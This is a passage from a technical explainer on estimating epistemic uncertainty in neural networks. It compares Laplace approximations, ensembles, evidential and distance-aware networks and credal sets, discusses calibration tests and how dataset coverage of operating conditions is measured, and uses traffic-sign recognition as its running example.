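The Laplace approximation turns this into a distribution. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights, narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. For small changes the network's output is roughly linear in the weights, so the uncertainty about the weights carries over to the prediction by a simple formula. For a network trained on squared error with weight decay of strength λ, the variance of the prediction at x is

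$$V_{\text{Laplace}}(x) = \sigma^2\, \varphi(x)^\top F_\lambda^{-1}\, \varphi(x), \qquad F_\lambda = \sum_i \varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top + \lambda \mathrm{I}$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, I is the identity matrix, and φ(x) is the gradient of the output, which contains one number per weight for how strongly that weight affects the prediction. The variance is large if the prediction depends on weights that the training images hardly used.

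The developer computes F_λ once from the training data, without retraining the network. Each new image then needs one forward pass and one gradient. For ten million weights, F_λ would have 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions ignore the interactions between layers or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

### Noisy labels or too few examples?

A high estimate for a kind of image may mean that its labels are unreliable or that there are too few such images, so a developer can't tell from the estimate alone what to repair. Nodet and George separate these causes by comparing two variance estimates from classical statistics.

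Both estimates use the same quantity, a_i(x) = φ(x)ᵀF_λ⁻¹φ(x_i), which measures how much the label of training example i influences the prediction at x. They differ in how noisy they assume that label to be:

$$V_{\text{Ho}}(x) = \sum_i \hat\sigma^2\, a_i(x)^2 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{HeC3}}(x) = \sum_i \hat u_i^2\, a_i(x)^2$$

Ho assumes that the noise is the same everywhere and uses the average squared error over the whole training set, σ̂². HeC3 uses each example's error, û_i, corrected to approximate the error the network would have made on that example had it not been trained on it. Unlike Ho, HeC3 therefore rises where the labels are locally noisy.

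Suppose a model estimates the distance to a sign and has one weight for each weather condition, so it predicts the average of the training labels for that condition. The training set has 1,000 images, and the labels for rain are unreliable. The average squared error over all 1,000 images is 2 m².

| Condition | Images | Average squared error (m²) | Ho (m²) | HeC3 (m²) | HeC3 ÷ Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
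| Clear | 890 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 100 | 11 | 0.020 | 0.112 | 5.6 |
| Snow | 10 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.123 | 0.6 |

Rain and snow look about equally uncertain by HeC3 alone, but their ratios differ. The ratio is high in rain, so the developer should correct the labels or give the model more informative inputs. In snow, both variances are large but the ratio is low, so the developer should collect more images.

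Nodet and George checked this reasoning on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They sorted the original classes into two groups for the network to tell apart, gave one class random labels and removed another from the training data. In one run, for example, trousers had random labels and bags were missing. The ratio identified test images of the noisy class with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing. It also predicted which mistakes would disappear after the researchers corrected the labels and continued training, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.94.

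The missing class was harder to find. Neither estimate exceeded an AUROC of 0.80 on digits or 0.69 on clothing, and the clothing result varied widely between runs. The formulas may explain why. If the weather model had no snow images, no training label would influence its prediction for snow, so every a_i and both estimates would be zero. The Laplace formula would instead give its largest possible value, σ²/λ. The effect is less extreme in real networks because they share weights between conditions, but a low value from Ho or HeC3 is still weak evidence that the training data cover a condition.

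The two estimates, Ho and HeC3, come fairly close to an ensemble at detecting errors in general. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of ten ResNets separated wrong from right predictions with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for Ho and 0.86 for HeC3. With a vision transformer, another type of image network, the ensemble reached 0.80 and both estimates reached 0.75. The estimates took minutes to compute, while the transformer ensemble took hours. When Nodet and George used only the last layer of the ResNet, the AUROC fell to 0.67 for Ho and 0.82 for HeC3. They derived the formulas for regression with squared error and have yet to derive a version for classification.

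### Evidential networks

Running a network many times may be too slow for a car, so some researchers train it to output its own uncertainty in a single pass. In 2018, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed a classifier that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes instead of softmax scores. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities:

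$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here the α_k are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, p̄_k is the expected probability of class k, and u is the epistemic estimate, which is 1 with no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. Three signs in a three-class problem could give the following values.

| Image | Evidence | Expected probabilities | u |
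|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Blurred sign of a familiar kind | 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar sign | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

The blurred sign and the unfamiliar one have the same expected probabilities, but u distinguishes them if the evidence is in fact low when a sign is unfamiliar.

The formula does not ensure this, however, because the "evidence" is an output of the network, not a count of training examples. The developer has to train the network with a special loss function. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that with many such losses, the epistemic estimate does not fall as the training data grow. Some variants also need out-of-distribution examples for training, which a developer may not have.

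### Distance-aware networks

Distance-aware networks also need only one pass. They assign high uncertainty to an input if its features, the numbers in the network's later layers, are far from those of the training images. In one version, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the developer trains a softmax classifier under a constraint, records the features of all the training images and fits a density to them, for example one Gaussian per class. The network then computes the features of a new image, and the density is evaluated at those features. A low density means high estimated epistemic uncertainty.

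The constraint limits how far the network may shrink or stretch the distances between inputs. Without it, a classifier could discard differences that don't help separate the training classes. For example, it could map a new kind of sign to the same features as a stop sign if both are red, and the density would then look normal.

Researchers disagree about how well distance-aware methods work. Gillis and Trappenberg place several of them in the top group for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, using a fraction of the computing resources an ensemble needs. Manchingal and colleagues cite evidence that the usual constraint does not effectively improve such detection or calibration. They also note that the density describes how unusual the input is, not how uncertain the prediction is. For example, a network can mislabel a familiar-looking sign that it tends to confuse with another, even when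 the sign has a high density.

### Learning to predict errors

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The developer freezes the finished network, runs labelled images through it and trains a small second model to predict the size of the error from the network's features. The network's own predictions don't change, which is useful if the network has already passed its tests.

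Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, combine such an error predictor with an epistemic estimate in one module. The error predictor outputs a variance, which Xu and Fan read as aleatoric uncertainty. For the epistemic estimate, the module takes the features m from one layer and produces altered features m′. Training rewards it for changing the features as much as possible while leaving the network's output the same. The estimate for a new image is the change in the output that remains:

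$$U_{\text{epis}}(x) = \lVert F(m) - F(m') \rVert_1$$

where F stands for the remaining layers of the network. On inputs like those in training, the module has learned changes that do no harm. On unfamiliar inputs the same kind of change is more likely to alter the prediction. Each image needs one ordinary pass, the module, and a second run through the remaining layers.

Xu and Fan tested the module on medical images with a ResNet18 classifier and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions on two datasets, and for separating familiar eye images from those in PAPILA, another glaucoma dataset.

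| Estimate | Errors, glaucoma images | Errors, skin lesions | Unfamiliar eye images (PAPILA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, error predictor | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.379 |
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.877 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 | 0.733 |
| Bayesian network | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.707 |

The 0.379 is a reason for caution about using an error predictor alone. The predictor was the best at finding errors on familiar glaucoma images, but it tended to give images from the other collection lower uncertainty than familiar ones, which is worse than guessing. It had learned from errors on one kind of data and had no examples of the other. When the unfamiliar inputs were everyday photographs, the error predictor instead outperformed the epistemic estimate, 0.983 to 0.898. The two outputs therefore do not correspond neatly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Xu and Fan did not include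 a deep ensemble, so the results don't show whether the module can replace one.

### Sets of probabilities

The sampling methods all average their predictions with equal weight. Critics object that the average hides how much the predictions disagree. Set-based methods instead keep a credal set, a set of class probabilities that all count as plausible. Some networks learn to output such a set directly. It takes less computation to use the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class. In the five-member example, the probability of a stop sign then lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

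The width of this interval, 0.6, can serve as the epistemic estimate. It depends only on the highest and lowest outputs. If the developer adds five more members that all output 0.9, the mutual information falls from 0.124 to 0.094 nats, but the interval stays the same because one member still outputs 0.3. The estimate is therefore cautious, but one badly trained member can determine it.

Manchingal and colleagues, who advocate set-based methods, report that these methods outperform ensembles and Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10. But the models they compared were also trained differently, so the advantage may not come from using sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. Fabio Cuzzolin is a co-author of both papers.

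Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of models, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, ten times each. From every model they took one collection of predictions and used it in two ways, as a list of equally weighted predictions and as a credal set. They then applied three uncertainty formulas to each, on 14 benchmarks with photographs, ships and tissue samples. Four of the formulas show the pattern:

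- **Mutual information** is the usual disagreement formula for a list of predictions.
- **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the predictions in the list lie from a central one.
- **Entropy difference** is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy within the credal set.
- **Generalised Hartley** measures how much probability the credal set leaves undivided between classes. With only two classes it equals the width of the interval.

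The scores below are AUROCs for detecting out-of-distribution images, averaged over all six kinds of models.

| Formula | Applied to | Ships from other sources | House numbers instead of CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | List | 0.869 | 0.766 |
| Wasserstein distance | List | 0.882 | 0.817 |
| Entropy difference | Set | 0.852 | 0.780 |
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 0.886 | 0.830 |

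On the house numbers, the best formula for sets beats the best formula for lists by 0.013. Changing the formula while keeping the list or the set changes the result by about 0.05. An engineer who already has an ensemble can therefore gain more by replacing mutual information than by adopting sets, and can do so without new training.

The entropy difference can give the same value to different amounts of epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, for example, the probability intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both get the maximum value because both include 0.5 (an even split) and 1 (certainty), even though the second leaves the probability completely open. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this, but computing it requires going through every subset of the classes, which means more than a trillion subsets for 40 traffic signs.

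The choice of formula mattered far less for rejecting uncertain predictions on the training task. For this use, the average scores of all six formulas were within 0.007 of each other on every dataset in the main comparison. All six used the same underlying predictions, which were mostly correct, so there was little left to improve.

### Results on a larger benchmark

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods using a common software package. It used ResNet50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and ran each method three times. An ordinary single network was hard to beat at rejecting likely errors, but deep ensembles and a set-based method clearly outperformed it at detecting images very different from ImageNet. Evidential methods did worse than the ordinary network at rejecting errors and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

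A developer who only wants to filter out errors on familiar inputs may therefore gain little from an estimator that needs a lot of computation. The extra computation is easier to justify if the function will receive inputs unlike its training data.

Hofman and colleagues also used each method to choose which examples to label next, a task where epistemic estimates should be most useful. On two tabular datasets, no method did better than labeling the examples for which an ordinary network's two highest class probabilities were closest. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did best, mainly because they predict better. Total uncertainty worked at least as well as the epistemic estimate on all these datasets. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the available estimates and not the idea of using epistemic uncertainty to choose examples.

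The table compares the methods by what a developer has to pay and what can go wrong.

| Method | Passes per input | Retraining needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout or stochastic depth | T, often 5 to 20 | None if the network already trains with random layers, otherwise fine-tuning | Varies a single solution, and results depend on which layers are random |
| Deep ensemble | M, often 5 to 10 | M full training runs | Cost grows with every member |
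| Laplace, Ho and HeC3 | 1, plus a gradient | None | Approximate curvature around a single solution; Ho and HeC3 can miss absent conditions |
| Evidential network | 1 | Yes, with a special loss | Learned "evidence" can be high on unfamiliar inputs |
| Distance-aware network | 1 | Usually, with a constraint | Measures how unusual an input is, not whether the prediction is wrong |
| Add-on error predictor | 1, plus the module | Only the module | Can fail on data unlike its own training examples |
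| Credal set from an ensemble | M | Same as the ensemble | One outlying member can set the width, and some formulas are slow with many classes |

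## Do the estimates track the real uncertainty?

Nobody can observe how much a network does not know about a photograph, so researchers can't compare an estimate of epistemic uncertainty with a true value, as they can with a predicted label. Instead, they judge the estimates by how well they serve some other task. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, call deep ensembles the gold standard based on results in out-of-distribution detection and calibration.

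### What the substitute tasks measure

In selective prediction, the developer rejects the inputs with the highest uncertainty estimates and counts the errors among the rest. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the best order for rejecting inputs is by expected loss, which corresponds to total uncertainty. The distant speed-limit sign, for example, could equally well be a 30 or an 80. Its correct epistemic estimate is zero because no training image would help, yet the network misreads such signs half the time. A developer using perfect epistemic estimates would therefore keep this image, and the estimates would score badly.

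Out-of-distribution detection uses images from another collection, and the result depends heavily on which collection the researcher picks. The task also treats unfamiliar inputs as uncertain, and Jiménez and colleagues cite an argument by Li and colleagues (2025) that it may be ill-posed for this reason. For example, a stop sign with a new kind of sticker is unlike the training images but may leave little doubt about its class.

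Active learning is the task that comes closest to testing whether the estimates track reducible uncertainty. The developer labels the inputs with the highest estimates, retrains the network and measures how quickly its accuracy rises. But these inputs usually come from a single pool of unlabelled images. If the pool contains no snow, the task cannot test whether the estimates are high for snow-covered signs.

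Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also showed that different formulas work best for different tasks. They define the epistemic estimate as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true class probabilities. With the logarithmic loss, this is mutual information. With the zero-one loss, which counts each error as 1, only disagreement about the most probable class matters. In the earlier example, the five members give "stop sign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Only the last gives the other class a higher probability, 0.7 against 0.3, so the zero-one estimate is (0.7 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.08. If that member gave "stop sign" 0.55 instead, the zero-one estimate would drop to zero, while mutual information would fall from 0.124 to 0.060 nats.

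The table shows how well each formula separated CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The scores are AUROCs for a ResNet18, averaged over three runs.

| Estimator | Logarithmic loss | Squared loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |

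The ranking of methods depends on the formula, since the ensemble beats the Laplace approximation with the logarithmic loss but loses to it with the zero-one loss. In active learning on digits, tissue and blood cells, the zero-one formula did best, although it was worst at detecting unfamiliar images. These scores help a developer choose a formula for a given task, but they can't show which value is closest to the true epistemic uncertainty.

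### Ensemble disagreement when the truth is known

Young used problems simple enough to calculate the true epistemic term, and proved that ensemble disagreement can miss it in two opposite ways.

The fifth theorem covers models that learn from many small problems at once, such as networks that make predictions from a few examples in their input. Suppose each training problem is a copy of the noisy two-region construction, again with ε = 0.1 but its own hidden bit J. The model receives samples only from region 0, so its best prediction in region 1 is 50/50.

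Young calls training consistent if the model approaches this best prediction as training continues. All members of the ensemble then converge to 50/50, and their disagreement falls to zero. But the true epistemic term stays at 0.368 nats, because anyone who learned J could still sharpen the prediction to 90/10. In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty faithfully, half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1.

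Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, about a thousandth of the true epistemic uncertainty of 0.368. The total uncertainty is still correct in the limit, at 0.693 nats, but the entropy split assigns all of it to the aleatoric term, which should be 0.325. A developer would conclude that no data could help, although ten labels from region 1 would remove nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary calibration checks do not reveal the mistake, because across all the problems half the labels in region 1 are 1, as the model predicts.

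A deep ensemble trained on a single dataset is closer to Young's sixth theorem, which concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. Many weight settings then fit the data exactly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training predictions and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's prediction at a new input x★ is

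$$V_{\text{ensemble}}(x_\star) = \alpha^2\, \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2$$

where P_N keeps only the part of x★ that lies in directions absent from the training inputs.

A model with two weights shows the effect. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 3. Training sets the first weight to 3 and never changes the second, so the prediction at (1, 1) is 3 plus the starting value of the second weight. With the same data, the members' predictions differ by about 0.1 if the engineer chose α = 0.1 and by about 1 if the engineer chose α = 1.

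The true uncertainty depends on what values the second weight could plausibly have. If those values have standard deviation τ, the true variance is τ²‖P_N x★‖², and the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times that. With τ = 1 and α = 0.1, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, varying α more than a hundredfold. The measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the true variance only where α equalled τ.

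In principle, an engineer can avoid this error by drawing the starting weights from a realistic prior and anchoring the training to it, as Young notes, citing Osband and colleagues (2018). Most ensembles do not do this. According to Young, practical ensembles, with limited training time and early stopping, fall somewhere between the cases the two theorems describe. Neither theorem therefore gives the size of the error for an ensemble that reads traffic signs, but together they show that disagreement among the ensemble's members depends on training settings unrelated to the road.

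### Comparison with repeated training

Simulations also allow a test of larger networks. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing many training sets from the same source, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much the predictions vary. The paper calls the result a reference distribution. It isn't a complete measure of the uncertainty, because the networks may all share an error, but a faithful estimate should at least come close to it.

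Jiménez and colleagues later extended the reference to random starting weights. The variance of a prediction then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{same data, new start}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{new data}}$$

Here D is the training set and γ stands for the random choices in training. The members of a standard deep ensemble all learn from one dataset, so their spread reflects only the first part, the variance due to γ. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference of 200 networks, ten for each of 20 simulated datasets, and found that the ensemble underestimated the variance. Other estimators also fell below the reference, including ensembles whose members each learned from a resampled version of the training set, which can't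 contain kinds of examples that the original lacks.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network learns to output its own uncertainty, but its training examples have only class labels. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the proposed loss functions do not reward the network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. An ordinary loss is called "proper" if, on average, it is lowest when the network predicts the true class probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same researchers, showed that no existing loss for evidential networks has the corresponding property for uncertainty about those probabilities.

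A two-class example shows why. Suppose 70% of the images of a certain kind are stop signs. A network that puts all its belief on a probability of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it instead spreads its belief evenly over 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is still 0.7, but the expected squared error rises by their variance, to 0.262. Training therefore favours removing the spread, even if the network has seen only ten such images.

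Other evidential losses depend only on the mean prediction. Beta distributions with parameters (7, 3) and (700, 300) both have a mean of 0.7, so they get the same loss, even though the epistemic estimate u is 0.2 for the first and 0.002 for the second. The data therefore can't determine which of them the network outputs.

To prevent both problems, developers add a regulariser that penalises low epistemic uncertainty, and they choose its strength, λ. Jürgens and colleagues proved that λ in effect fixes a total "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. The network can distribute this budget among the examples, but the total does not come from the amount of data.

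Their experiments used a two-class problem with a single input feature and 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. For the reference, they trained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets. Without the regulariser, the networks trained on average loss had almost no spread. The regulariser widened it, but the estimates remained far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying λ from 0.001 to 0.5 barely changed this distance. In 40 runs on one dataset, the networks trained on the mean prediction without a regulariser ended with widely varying estimates.

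Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, also from 2024, Shen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real datasets. They argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they detect these well despite poor uncertainty estimates. Combining the networks with uncertainty about the weights improves the estimates but takes more computation. Even the relative ranking is not assured, since evidential networks were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images in the 2026 *probly* comparison.

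### Whether the two kinds separate in practice

Developers split total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts to choose a remedy, such as a better camera for the first or more photographs of snow for the second. If the two estimates rise and fall together, the split does little to help them choose. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that the estimates can be highly correlated. Jiménez and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt the usual formulas.

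Correlation between the two estimates does not alone prove that an estimator has failed. Night images may be both noisier and rarer than daylight images, so both uncertainties should be higher at night. A better test is to change one source of uncertainty and check whether only the matching estimate changes. When Nodet and George did this, noisy labels were easy to recognise, but missing classes were not.

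The 2024 benchmark also suggested that different tasks may need different measures. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier developed this idea in December 2025 by deriving measures from each task's loss. This approach avoids the question of whether any measure matches the true value.

In 2024, Fellaji and Pennerath reported in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* that a Bayesian network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can collapse as the network grows. One would expect it to rise, because with the same training data, a larger network has more weight settings that fit. A developer who sees lower estimates after switching to a larger network therefore can't infer that epistemic uncertainty has fallen. The paper also found that the estimate can move the wrong way when the amount of training data changes. Jiménez and colleagues later observed that some Bayesian methods do give higher estimates when data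 are scarce, but attributed this to a failure to learn the underlying distribution.

### Tests of epistemic calibration

Ordinary calibration compares a model's average prediction with observed frequencies and ignores the spread of the predictions being averaged. Two recent tests try to include that spread. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues published one for set-based estimates in August 2025. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposed one for ensembles and other methods that produce several predictions.

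Hoarau's test groups inputs by the pattern of outputs the members give. Let q be the share of inputs in a group that belong to the class in question. A model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the average squared distance of the members' outputs from q equals the variance of those outputs.

The five outputs, which range from 0.3 to 0.9, have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.052. If 70% of the images with this pattern are stop signs, the outputs' average squared distance from the true rate of 0.7 is also 0.052, and the condition holds. If only 50% are stop signs, the average squared distance from 0.5 is 0.092, which exceeds the variance by an error of 0.04.

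This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose all five members output 0.7 on half the images and show the divided pattern on the other half. If 85% of the first half and 55% of the second are stop signs, then 70% are stop signs overall and ordinary calibration looks perfect. Hoarau's measure shows an error in both halves.

But the measure says less about the spread than its name suggests. For M members with outputs p_m and mean p̄, the average squared distance is

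$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q-p_m)^2 = (q-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the variance, so subtracting the epistemic estimate cancels the spread and leaves only (q − p̄)², which in the example is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. A single well-calibrated network with no spread would therefore pass, and so would Young's collapsed ensemble if the test covered many problems with different J values. Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes, the spread contains no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. A pass is therefore good evidence about the mean prediction, but it does not show that a small spread means little is left to learn.

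Hoarau evaluated several methods on simulated data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The image tests used compressed features and ten yes-or-no tasks, such as telling cats from everything else. A Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that fit its assumption of a straight boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-10, only random forests (collections of decision trees) had a larger error among the methods the test was designed for. Monte Carlo dropout and a related method that switches off individual connections did comparatively well. Three methods based on distance or density came last, but they don't produce the multiple predictions the test requires. Hoarau generated artificial predictions for these methods and included them only as illustrations.

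The test is also limited to two classes, and the number of groups grows quickly with the size of the ensemble. Dividing each of five members' outputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 possible groups, most of which would be empty in any realistic test set. Hoarau therefore also allows clustering similar patterns, which makes the comparison less exact.

### Large pretrained models

The methods that work for a small classifier are often unavailable to users of a large language model. The model's developer may not disclose the training data, so users can't measure how far a new input is from it, and training several such models for an ensemble would be very expensive. Users instead rely on confidence that the model states in words, variation between repeated answers, or another model trained to predict errors.

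*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared stated confidence, variation between sampled forecasts, and the additional model's estimate on forecasts of future events. The additional model outputs a Beta distribution over the probability of the event, and the variance of that distribution is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The paper measured how each estimate relates to the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Stated confidence was a noisy guide to this error. Variation between sampled forecasts was more informative, but distinguished less well between forecasts with high uncertainty. The variance of the Beta distribution tracked the error most consistently, across several language models.

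This result shows that the Beta variance is a useful warning of errors, but not that it measures missing knowledge. Beta distributions with parameters (5, 5) and (9, 1) represent the same amount of evidence, but their variances are 0.023 and 0.008 because the variance is larger when the mean is closer to 0.5. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities, 0.5 and 0.9, would still have expected Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09, in the same ratio as the variances. The variance can therefore track the error closely even when all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

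*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), which deals with paired images and text, converts its raw "epistemic" score into a probability of error. It first sets aside pairs in which the image and text do not match. It then fits a rising curve that maps the score to the observed share of errors in meaning among the remaining pairs. The same data determine whether a higher raw score means a higher or lower risk. The resulting number is easy to interpret, but it estimates the error rate only for inputs like those used to fit the curve.

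When one language model is sampled repeatedly, an error built into its weights can appear in every answer, because the answers differ only in the model's random choice of words. Training more models might not help, because Young's fifth theorem covers predictors that learn from examples in their input, which is a common way to use language models. The theorem requires training to come close to the best possible prediction, and it is unknown whether this holds for current language models.

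### What a low value means

An uncertainty estimate with the wrong scale can still be useful. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires the estimates to rank inputs correctly. In Young's formula for linear ensembles, the ensemble variance differs from the true variance by the constant factor (α/τ)², so the ensemble ranks every input correctly even when its values are 100 times too small. The deep ensemble's AUROC of 0.860 on CIFAR-100 also depends only on the order of the values. A car could use such a ranking to slow down or ignore the network's output when the estimate exceeds some threshold.

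The ranking fails when training has removed the disagreement between members, as in Young's fifth theorem, or when all members make the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of estimator in safety-critical applications, because each reflects different sources of uncertainty. A high value from any estimator gives the developer a reason to investigate, but even when all the values are low, the estimators may share a bias, since they usually learn from the same images.

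A low value shows only that the predictions the method compares are similar for this input. Before treating it as a sign that the prediction is reliable, the developer needs to check that low values went with few errors on labelled images of the same kind. The result of this check applies only to one trained network and one set of training options. Changing α or λ can change the values even when what the network has learned about signs stays the same, so a threshold of 0.05 nats that worked for one version may let through far more errors in the next.

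## Which choices about data reduce epistemic uncertainty?

If a dataset lacks snow-covered stop signs, adding labelled pictures of them reduces the network's uncertainty about such signs, whereas more summer pictures may barely reduce it. The same holds for any other missing condition. Developers therefore start by listing the conditions in which the network must work and counting how many of them appear in the data.

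### Finding the missing combinations

The list comes from the ODD. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to write an ODD for the learned component, in finer detail than the operating conditions of the AI-based system that contains it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table that gives each parameter a range and a distribution. The requirements for the dataset follow from this table. For a network that reads traffic signs, a simple version could have six features with four levels each.

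| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Road | Motorway, rural, main urban, residential |
| Distance | Under 20 m, 20–40 m, 40–80 m, over 80 m |
| State of the sign | Clean, dirty, partly covered, damaged |
| Viewing angle | Head-on, slight, moderate, steep |

Annotators then record the level of every feature for every image. External data can save some of this work. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for planning urban driving datasets. It considers taking the weather from Open-Meteo and road information from OpenStreetMap, but warns that both may be less accurate than information from the dataset itself.

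The six features have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, or cells, and a seventh feature would raise the number to 16,384. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example with 20 conditions at three levels each, which makes 3,486,784,401 cells, too many for any developer to collect an image for each.

Cheng and colleagues instead look at k features at a time and check whether the data contain every combination of their levels. In the simplest version, the k-projection coverage of a dataset D is

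$$\mathrm{cov}_k(D) = \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-way combinations found in } D}{\text{number of possible } k\text{-way combinations}}$$

Six features with four levels each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 240 pairwise combinations. Every image contains 15 of them, one per pair, so full pairwise coverage takes at least 16 images.

| Features considered together | Combinations | Images needed, at least |
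|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 240 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 64 |
| All 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

In the example with 20 conditions, the number of combinations to cover falls from 3.5 billion to 1,710 for pairs and 30,780 for triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for triples, which leaves out a factor of three.) Cheng and colleagues also let experts attach weights to the levels. If snow and stop signs each have a weight of 3, the data must contain nine images with both before that combination counts as fully covered. Their prototype searches for new scenarios that fill as many gaps as possible at once, then produces matching images with a traffic simulator and image synthesis.

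Some empty cells don't need filling because they cannot occur or cannot matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply this idea to a network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Even a simplified version has 192,000 cells, with 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own climb rate and 60 for the time until the closest approach. Physical constraints removed roughly 60% of the space. For example, two aircraft far apart in altitude cannot collide within a few seconds. The method produces a list of uncovered cells, which developers can turn into new scenarios. Stefani and colleagues also allow developers to remove cells that are possible but improbable, if the certification authority accepts this.

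Data that covers every pair of conditions can still miss most of the full combinations. In the traffic-sign example, forty well-chosen images can contain all 240 pairs and leave 99% of the cells empty. They would show snow on an unlit night and a partly covered sign in snow, but perhaps never a partly covered sign in snow on an unlit night. If the network fails only when those three conditions coincide, the images may miss the failure even though pairwise coverage is complete. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's output is right. Stefani and colleagues compare this to software testing, where running a faulty line reveals the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the error reaches the output.

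Another weakness is that the count includes only features somebody thought of. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its developers had trained it on images of the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose triangular rotor pylon resembles a cone. They could have filled every cell in a table of weather, light and distance without discovering this problem. They examined which image features drove the output and learned that they needed images of other helicopters and of cones.

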